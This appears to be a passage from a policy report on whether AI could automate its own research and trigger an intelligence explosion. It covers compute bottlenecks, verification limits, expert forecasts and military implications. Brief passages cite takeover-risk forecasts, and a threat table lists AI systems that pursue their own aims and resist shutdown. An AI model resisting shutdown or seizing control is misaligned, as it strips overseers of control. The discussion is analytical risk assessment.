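Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The usual formula is:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

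F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute stays at 1 and both weights are one half. If σ is 0.5, F equals 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L), which approaches 2 as L grows, so adding labour can at most double research effort. If σ is 2, F equals (0.5 + 0.5√L)², and a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort about 30-fold.

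| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4 times | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | No ceiling |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a software-driven explosion at different elasticities of substitution between compute and labour. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find over time. But in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition is that r exceeds 1.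 If it is exactly 1 and compute and labour have equal weights, r must exceed 2, because labour counts for only half of research effort.

#### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to researchers' wages.

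Their first version measures research compute in raw operations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. The second measures it by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

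The two versions differ on whether compute became cheaper. The price of each operation fell, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if it could replace staff. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as experiments became more expensive, they probably could not replace it with staff.

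The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the estimates, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

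#### Whether experiments have to grow with training runs

Whether limited compute for experiments slows the feedback loop depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If a company can learn enough from experiments a thousandth of the size of its largest run, it can run 1,000 of them with the compute of one full-sized run. But that number is still fixed, so to remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest run, because they make both more efficient by the same factor.

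Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies with historical evidence. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Progress should have slowed if it depended on those experiments, but it did not. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because companies were also hiring quickly and the extra staff could have made up for the lost experiments.

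Forethought also questions the use of estimates from other industries. Elasticities of substitution between labour and capital usually fall between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap AI progress at 2 to 100 times today's pace. But those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. A company could also switch to methods that need few large experiments, and it would need only one of them to work.

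Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1 and that the bottleneck has little effect in the early stages. The table gives some reason to doubt that the early effect is small, since a ten-thousandfold increase in labour produces only 15 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.83 and 100 times at an elasticity of 1. Forethought gives only a 10 to 40% chance that efficiency could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

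Companies could narrow the range themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Using AI agents instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. Companies could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

### Tasks that only people can do

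Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 of those days' work a hundred times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days, but people still need 10 days for the rest, so the whole project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times as fast.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies this rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to science in general. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the total speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/S). Once AI is fast, its speed matters much less than the share of the work it can do. If AI could do 99 of the 100 days' work at the same speed, the project would take two days instead of eleven.

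Amdahl's law treats the human share of the work as fixed, but AI has been taking over more of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates how quickly that share would have to shrink. In its model, AI must take over new research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human tasks will limit progress. AI must also become more efficient fast enough, because a company that automates more tasks with the same chips has less AI labour for each one.

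Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI cannot yet do. If humans were doing 50% of the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

Each requirement has a threshold of 1, as r does. Tadepalli's central estimate for automation is 3.45, after removing the progress that came from extra training compute, and the central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. In simulations that varied the inputs across their published ranges, both were above the threshold in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases. Better measurements of efficiency would also do the most to settle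 the question, because an explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

An important weakness of the model is that it ranks tasks only by how long they take people. Deciding to abandon a line of research might take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The human share could therefore shrink quickly and then stop shrinking at a few percent. If it stayed at 2%, research could still become up to 50 times as fast. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so that bottleneck could apply even if both requirements hold.

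#### Choosing questions, judging evidence and giving up

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI appeared most useful for engineering tasks such as coding at the time of a July 2025 workshop. Later studies suggest that scientific judgement is still a weakness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a test in which 12 leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic about whether they were sound. In another test, AI agents carried out whole research projects. The best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to a major conference when an automated reviewer saw only the text, but less well when reviewers also examined the code and results. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a study in which agents failed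 to recognise that an approach had failed and to start again.

Chen and colleagues describe at least one counterexample, an AI system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model after pretraining, with no person involved. It chose the data and methods, launched the training and decided which changes to keep. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching record highs, but its results on the outside test stopped improving. The system concluded that the internal score had become misleading and began to treat a high score as a warning sign. It finished eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. The result shows that AI can abandon a bad measure of success. It doesn't show that AI can choose a good question, because people had set the goal and the range of options.

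### Work that takes calendar time

If every improvement required a new three-month training run, a company could produce only about four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had.

The usual reply is that companies can keep improving the same model after pretraining. The autonomous project that Chen and colleagues describe completed four rounds of this within weeks. More efficient training would also let a shorter run reach the same performance. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far these methods can go. Companies could help answer this by publishing how much each model improved after pretraining and how soon the gains began to shrink.

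Testing could also take longer as models improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists the rising cost of validation among the constraints on long-term growth, and notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

#### Why a million researchers may not be enough

Some work takes time because each step depends on the one before. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments also contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones.

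Companies can develop tools that let more researchers work at once, such as systems for coordinating teams of AI agents. Trammell considers three possibilities:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard growth model still applies.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
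- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's experiment logs. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-off jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

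Faster thinking could speed up research even where adding researchers would not. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so adding agents does not produce them sooner. An AI system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of this thinking in less than four days, though it would still have to wait for its experiments.

Trammell proposes a test that companies could run now. They would give larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

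### Whether a computer can check the answer

Salvaggio mainly objects that much of AI's recent progress has been in tasks whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong. He argues that the benchmarks behind METR's assessment of Anthropic also use such tasks. If so, better scores would show real progress in coding and mathematics, but not in the other abilities models need to improve themselves. He adds that agents based on the same model lack variety. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own speaker, which produces noise instead of a clearer signal.

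Chen and colleagues, whose survey Salvaggio quotes, provide much of the evidence for this view. They rank the ways of checking an AI system's work by reliability:

1. Formal proof checkers, which never accept a false proof.
2. Software tests and benchmarks, which are reliable but incomplete.
3. AI judges, which are only as good as their own judgement.
4. The model's confidence in its own answer, which is the easiest to game.

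Across the surveyed papers, self-improvement was strongest where the checks were most reliable. In one experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded their earlier answers. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

The best reply is that AI research is largely checkable, because running new training code shows whether it works. This counts as an outside check even if no person is involved. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a similar distinction, although it is sceptical about self-improvement. A loop is closed in the harmful sense when models from one family supply the training targets, the evidence and the evaluation, with no independent sign of what is correct.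 Salvaggio's microphone comparison fits that kind of loop, but not one that runs real experiments.

Chen and colleagues point out that a system with honest and accurate tests could still spend its time on a question that is no longer worth answering. They therefore say the sign to watch for is a system that can reliably judge research directions, not another high benchmark score. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that self-improvement is possible only in fields where some check exists, so developers who want to extend it should build better checks.

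On this evidence, poor feedback is more likely to limit an acceleration to some fields than to prevent it. Even a limited acceleration could affect national security. AI can learn quickly from its own attempts at cyber attack, for example, because an attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails.

### Factories, laboratories and slow adoption

Physical work limits what AI can do outside the company that builds it. *AI accelerating scientific discovery* contrasts A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that worked through 58 target materials in 17 days, with Kosmos, an AI system that can complete 200 runs in half a day because its experiments are computations. The numbers are not directly comparable because the two do different work, but A-Lab's pace depends partly on how fast its furnaces heat, which a better model would not change.

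Chan and colleagues argue that even AI that surpassed people at most tasks might not speed up technological progress very much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would have to obtain specialised materials, and both would have to comply with regulations. An extremely capable model could therefore design a new weapon or medicine years before anyone could produce it in quantity.

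Politics and slow adoption could weaken the loop by limiting compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also argue that even minor obstacles to deploying models would reduce revenue, leaving companies less money for chips. This is a strong reason to doubt an acceleration that depends on the wider economy.

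Slow adoption is a much weaker objection to a software-driven feedback loop, which does not depend on hospitals, banks or ministries adopting new models. Toner and colleagues warn that AI progress could accelerate hugely in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside. A government that judged the danger by AI's effect on the economy could therefore remain reassured for too long.

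### Limits that come too late

A limit can prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow a dangerous burst of progress. Suppose efficiency doubles every 4.5 months before automation, and automation then gives a company a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.83, with equal weights, and that λ is 1 and β is 0.72, one of the pairs used earlier to illustrate an r of 1.39.

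The pace of progress immediately becomes six times as fast. It then starts to fall, because limited compute constrains the growing AI workforce and new ideas keep getting harder to find. Efficiency still rises sixfold in the first three months, which would take about a year at the old pace. After 11 months, efficiency has risen 36-fold, nearly two years' worth of progress, and the pace has fallen back to its original level. Because progress slows after the initial jump, it never meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

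With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase in labour only doubles the pace. The pace returns to its old level after about four and a half months. By then the company has made roughly six months' worth of progress, a gain of about a month and a half that a defence ministry would barely notice.

Both elasticities are below 1, so either would rule out a software-driven explosion under Whitfill and Wu's test. How far the elasticity falls below 1 may matter as much to a planner as whether it does.

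## How likely experts think it is, and why they disagree

Forecasters' published odds on events before 2029 range from 8% to more than 60%, partly because they disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

Some experts estimate the odds of fully automating AI research, some the odds of the intelligence explosion that might follow, and some the odds of superhuman AI. Superhuman AI, which outperforms the best human experts, could also come from many years of steadier progress.

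### Forecasts by individuals

Two forecasts concern full automation. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives odds that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives odds that all AI research will be automated.

Several newer forecasts come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guests. Patel explains his own in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he interviews an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. Christiano also gave odds of an AI takeover, reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*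 (2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brings together Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | By May 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
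| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% within a year; near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
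| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same event | Over 50% before 2029 |

Clark gave twice the odds that Redwood Research gave for nearly the same event by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2027 because AI research needs some creativity, which models had not yet shown in a major way. In May he could cite a Google model that had attempted about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and solved only 13, of which its team considered one interesting. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later weakens his reason for expecting a delay, at least if creativity in mathematics carries over to AI research. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark says he will conclude that the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that people have to fix.

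OpenAI has published goals but no probability estimates. It wanted an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026", as Clark notes, and an automated researcher by March 2028. These goals show what the company is trying to build, but a company can set a target it doesn't expect to meet.

Erdil and Kokotajlo are easier to compare because they gave odds on the same event, an explosion before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 20% and Kokotajlo at 50%. They agreed that these odds are not hugely different, since either would justify serious preparation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so an official who asked only for his median would not learn that he sees a one-in-five chance of an explosion more than a decade earlier.

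Christiano's takeover figures also depend on whether people can control advanced AI. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people who want to stop them cannot. Assuming only the superintelligence in his other forecast could take over, his figures imply about a 30% chance of a takeover within the year if such a system exists. Christiano expects faster progress than Clark, although his 10% risk of takeover is lower than Clark's 60%.

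Many of these forecasters have changed their minds. Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) originally saw a substantial chance of superhuman coders in or before 2027 in *Timelines Forecast*, the coding forecast published with *AI 2027*. A month later, Lifland responded to feedback by moving the likely date somewhat later. Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027, the year given in the original scenario.

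*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links many of the November revisions, including Christiano's forecasts and a new update from the *AI 2027* team, to METR's assessment of Anthropic. These forecasts are therefore not independent evidence. If METR's estimate of a doubled pace proved too high, several of them would probably have to change.

### Surveys and interviews

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. They asked participants how likely AI was to progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms.

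The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. It would be much less extreme than an intelligence explosion, but the deadline is tight. If progress continued at its old pace through 2027, meeting it would require five years' worth of progress in 2028 alone.

Participants also estimated the odds that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029 if AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Both groups thought AI could become this good at research without causing such an acceleration. When the experts assumed instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

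METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The study also predates the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

In a larger and newer survey, conducted in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panel members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

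The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 if it arrived this century, or roughly 20% overall. Erdil gives a roughly 20% chance that an explosion will produce superhuman AI by 2029.

The survey results are consistent with early automation of AI research. A company could automate its own laboratory years before AI could do every office job, and the survey's definition excludes systems that a company does not release. An intelligence explosion that soon produced better AI lawyers, doctors and managers would be much harder to reconcile with the experts' dates.

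For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 about the reasons for their views. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. The numbers may not represent the wider field, because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations.

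### Three views of where AI is heading

*Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, divides the policy debate into three camps.

The "mirage" camp thinks that AI is overhyped and that its current limitations will persist. They compare AI to cryptocurrencies and earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. They argue that companies choose flattering demonstrations, that benchmarks are easy to game, and that the industry may never become profitable. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the technical part of this view, but the financial part is harder to dismiss while Anthropic's spending commitments equal many years of its revenue.

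The "normal technology" camp expects AI to be very important but thinks its effects will take decades to spread. The usual comparison is electricity, which raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who named this view in April 2025, reject the idea of AI as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". The camp also argues that models are unreliable, since one may solve a difficult coding problem and then fail at a similar one.

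The "autonomous power" camp thinks today's systems could lead within years to AI that far surpasses people and pursues its own goals. Its members compare AI to biological evolution or a pandemic, and many of them expect automated research to speed up progress. Kokotajlo and Christiano are closest to this camp.

Many people hold parts of more than one view. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% about as much as agriculture, and 11% about as much as the rise of humans.

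Some recent sceptics accept that a feedback loop exists. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* (2026) expresses some doubt about an intelligence explosion but suggests that self-improvement may already have started. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that models will improve but doubts that society will change as quickly. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) argues against the fast takeoff that many AI researchers expect.

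### Which premises they dispute

Continued growth in inputs is the least disputed premise outside the mirage camp. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's late 2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, expected the capacity of very large data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, 2.6 times the 2024 level. Some participants thought the construction boom was a bubble.

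Experts disagree more about research skill. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel remains concerned about a related weakness, saying that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. He changed his mind about AI research after watching rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

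People who agree that AI will automate research can still disagree about diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. They give no probability for an intelligence explosion, and *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they consider it far from certain. In the interviews, 11 researchers named compute as a possible constraint and five named data.

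Experts in METR's pilot were much more confident of acceleration if AI could replace researchers than if it could only complete month-long projects. Much of their doubt was therefore about whether AI would have the skills to do research. Some superforecasters remained sceptical even if AI could replace researchers, which suggests that they expected diminishing returns or bottlenecks to limit progress.

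The same study found an even larger disagreement about whether states and societies could adapt. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling of world energy use in one year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A large gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had become ten times as fast. Better evidence about the feedback loop might therefore do little to resolve the disagreement about its consequences.

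### How the premises combine

Small disagreements about individual premises can produce large differences in the overall odds. The table gives invented figures for three forecasters estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2031. At each step, the middle forecaster's probability is 20 percentage points below the optimist's and 20 points above the sceptic's.

| Premise | Optimist | Middle | Sceptic |
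|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| AI takes over AI research | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Feedback outruns diminishing returns | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| No bottleneck stops it early | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| All four, multiplied | 35% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The optimist's overall probability is almost 20 times the sceptic's. The actual gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo could come from smaller disagreements about each premise. Someone who gave each of the four premises a 67% chance would reach Erdil's 20%, and someone who gave each 84% would reach 50%.

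Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold. People often estimate each premise separately instead, which can make the result too low.

Suppose the middle forecaster thinks AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. If it is easy, the four premises have chances of 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%, and the chance that all four are true is 52%. If it is hard, the chances are 50%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and the chance that all four are true is 0.6%. The average for each premise is the same as in the table, but the overall chance rises from 10.5% to 26%.

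The real premises probably share causes in this way. AI that is good at research would attract more investment, and it might design experiments that need less compute. But some facts would make one premise more likely and another less likely. If growing compute explains most past progress, continued scaling looks more valuable, but the returns to research are probably lower than they appear. Progress could also accelerate even if one of the premises is false, for example if better chips made up for weak returns in software.

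### How much weight each group deserves

Staff at AI companies have an advantage in forecasting because they can see unreleased models and internal data, though Clark says he relied mainly on public information for his forecast. The companies also have a financial reason to sound confident. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies constantly need to raise money and manage investors' expectations. The companies may also attract people who already expect self-reinforcing progress, and their staff then work every day with colleagues who share their views.

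Christiano's forecast is harder to dismiss as marketing because he wants AI companies, including the one whose board he has joined, to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. But his career in AI safety may make him more likely than most to expect danger.

Academics have less to gain from high forecasts, but interviewees described an academic culture that rewards criticism. One said that researchers who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Most academics also cannot see the internal evidence that might change their minds.

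Past forecasts provide some check on all these groups. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the best score on a difficult coding benchmark would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five, but the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the 2026 survey, experts expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

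Other forecasts have been too optimistic, as the earlier AI booms show. Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 may become another example. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that this prediction will have clearly failed by mid-2027. The prediction is also hard to score because some of Anthropic's statements implied odds above 50% and others did not.

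For *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. These short-term results give planners little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the odds of a disaster, and neither group has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions.

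## What rapid self-improvement would change between states

The fifth premise is that new capabilities would affect states before those states could adapt. Mitre testified to the Senate that AGI could create five national security problems. Steady progress might eventually bring all five, but acceleration would add to each.

| Problem | The danger | What acceleration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive weapons | One state suddenly gains a weapon that others cannot counter, such as a cyber attack that also disables the means of retaliation | A small lead becomes a large gap before rivals can respond |
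| Shifts in power | AI changes what makes a state strong, for example by making forces easier to find | States that adopt AI slowly fall behind within a single planning cycle |
| Mass-destruction weapons for non-experts | AI guides people who could not have built a dangerous weapon alone | More dangerous abilities spread before defences are ready |
| AI systems that act on their own | An AI system pursues its own aims and resists shutdown | People oversee less of the research and have less time to find faults |
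| Instability | Fear of losing the race leads to conflict | Leaders have less time to check whether the fear is justified |

Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that rushed to build a decisive weapon before its rival would have less time to make sure it could control the AI involved.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose one country's AI is four months behind another's. At today's pace, the gap equals four months of progress. If both countries progress ten times as fast and the lag stays at four months, the gap equals 40 months of progress at today's pace.

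| Pace, compared with today | Value of a 4-month lag, in today's progress | Value of a 12-month lag | Lag that would keep the gap at 4 months' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 months | 1 year | 4 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 2 years | 2 months |
| 5 times | 20 months | 5 years | 24 days |
| 10 times | 40 months | 10 years | 12 days |

Something like the second row may already have happened. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, a competitor four months behind Anthropic now trails by about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in eight months.

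The full gap takes time to open because it equals the progress the leader has made in the past four months. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the pace reaches ten times its starting level after 17 months but is slower for most of the preceding four months, so the gap at month 17 is worth about 22 months of progress at the starting pace. It reaches 40 months only if the leader sustains the tenfold pace for another four months.

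A constant lag also limits how long any one advantage lasts. The follower gets the leader's current model, or one as good, in four months. By then the leader has something better, but the follower may be able to counter what the leader built earlier. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader has to use its technical lead quickly or keep extending it.

### Whether the first mover could win a war

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, contains conflicting views on the main danger of such a race. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI far more capable than people is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

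A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. To remove that threat, the attacker would need a near-perfect defence or a first strike that eliminated every weapon. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. With an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the attacker's task harder by using decoys or switching to delivery methods that missile defences do not cover.

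Economic growth would not make it safe for a country to attack a nuclear-armed state. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States. A country that became much richer through AI would still face nuclear weapons if it attacked China or the United States.

This argument is persuasive about a nuclear power's home territory but less reassuring about other territory. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take land from a non-nuclear opponent, or land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A nuclear power that felt less secure might build more weapons or put its forces on a more dangerous footing.

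Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers must cross ground and expose themselves. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that the US military use AI to support mass, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience. Most of these would help a force survive if its enemy became better at finding targets.

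#### When defenders need time to respond

In Fearon's account, defenders stay safe by adapting, which takes time. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on their being hard to find. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

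The tenfold figure is an assumption, and it could be much too high if physical work limits the pace. If building equipment and testing it at sea took up half of a sensing programme's time, and AI could not shorten that half, the programme could at most double its pace. The decade would then bring at most 20 years of progress instead of 100. That would still be a serious problem for a state whose submarines are designed to serve for decades. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have raised the same concern about weapons built to last 30 or 50 years, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*.

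### How long a lead takes to use

A military has to turn a new capability into equipment, training and plans before using it in a war. Fearon gives the example of an AI system with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody would still have to build factories and settle thousands of small questions, often among people with conflicting interests. He suspects the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient.

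Suppose country A develops a capability four months before country B. If A needs three years to put it into service and B needs two, B's forces will have it eight months before A's do. Mitre similarly argues that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

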